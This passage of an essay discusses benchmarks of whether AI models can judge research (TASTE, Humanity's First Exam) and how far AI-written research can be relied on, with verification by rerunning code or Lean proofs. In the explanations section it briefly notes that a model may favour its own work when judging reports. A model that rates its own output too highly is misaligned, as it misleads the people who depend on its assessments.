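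Judging research seems to be at least as hard for models as doing it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers estimated 77% agreement for humans. With so few pairs, coin tosses would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the best model may have been barely able to judge the proposals. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Those models came out in the same year as the proofs, so being good at mathematics doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgment.

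*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are reliable on simple questions. Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. So the mistakes are spread over more than 3% of the questions, and a model that has just answered one correctly may get a close variant wrong. For comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five versions in a row right 86% of the time.

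### Other explanations

The predictive account explains some of these failures well. A model that writes what reports usually contain will reuse common ideas and give minor findings as much space as major ones. It may also prefer its own work, because it generates text to which it assigns high probability.

But a model that carries out procedures could fail in the same ways. In mathematics, a model can often tell that an idea is bad, for instance when an inequality points the wrong way, and try another. A dull idea for a report gives no such signal, so a model that searches very well but has no way to test quality would stop at its first attempt. Developers can also reward correct proofs much more easily than good judgment, so models have had less useful practice at judgment. If these explanations are right, better training might close the gap without changing the kind of mechanism the model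 uses.

Other causes have little to do with reasoning. Epoch's employees know what their colleagues want and what the organization has published, and a model working from a written task may not. In *TASTE*, the human figure of 77% suggests that experts often disagree, so the models were partly failing to predict opinion. A more informative test would have someone try two proposals, then ask models which one worked better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text.

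These tests therefore don't strongly support either account. They do show that a model's success on problems a program can mark is a poor guide to its performance on other work. For example, two models with nearly equal benchmark scores performed differently on work that a program can't mark.

### Relying on AI-written research

Clear structure and fluent argument are no better evidence of real work in a model's report than in its reasoning trace. Given the results of *TASTE*, a second model is not yet a good substitute for a careful reader. The model that wrote the report is an even worse substitute if it is biased toward its own work.

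AI-written research is safer to rely on when a machine or a patient person can test its claims. One can rerun the code, recompute a table from the original data, or repeat the whole analysis from scratch to see whether the conclusion holds. People still have to judge some things about a checked proof. Gasarch warns that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one intended, and says that even experts found most of the October papers hard to read. Wood noticed that the unit distance paper didn't properly credit closely related earlier work, a problem Lean can't detect.

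Khanna, Putterman and Song used a language model carefully in their work on a classic problem in computer science. They presented a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a question that had been open for decades. According to the passage that Aaronson quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human help. The three researchers then verified the argument and rewrote it more simply. They could verify it because a proof can establish whether the method works on every network. Careful reading can also find mistakes in a safety proposal, but it may take years of trying the proposal out to learn whether it was a good idea.
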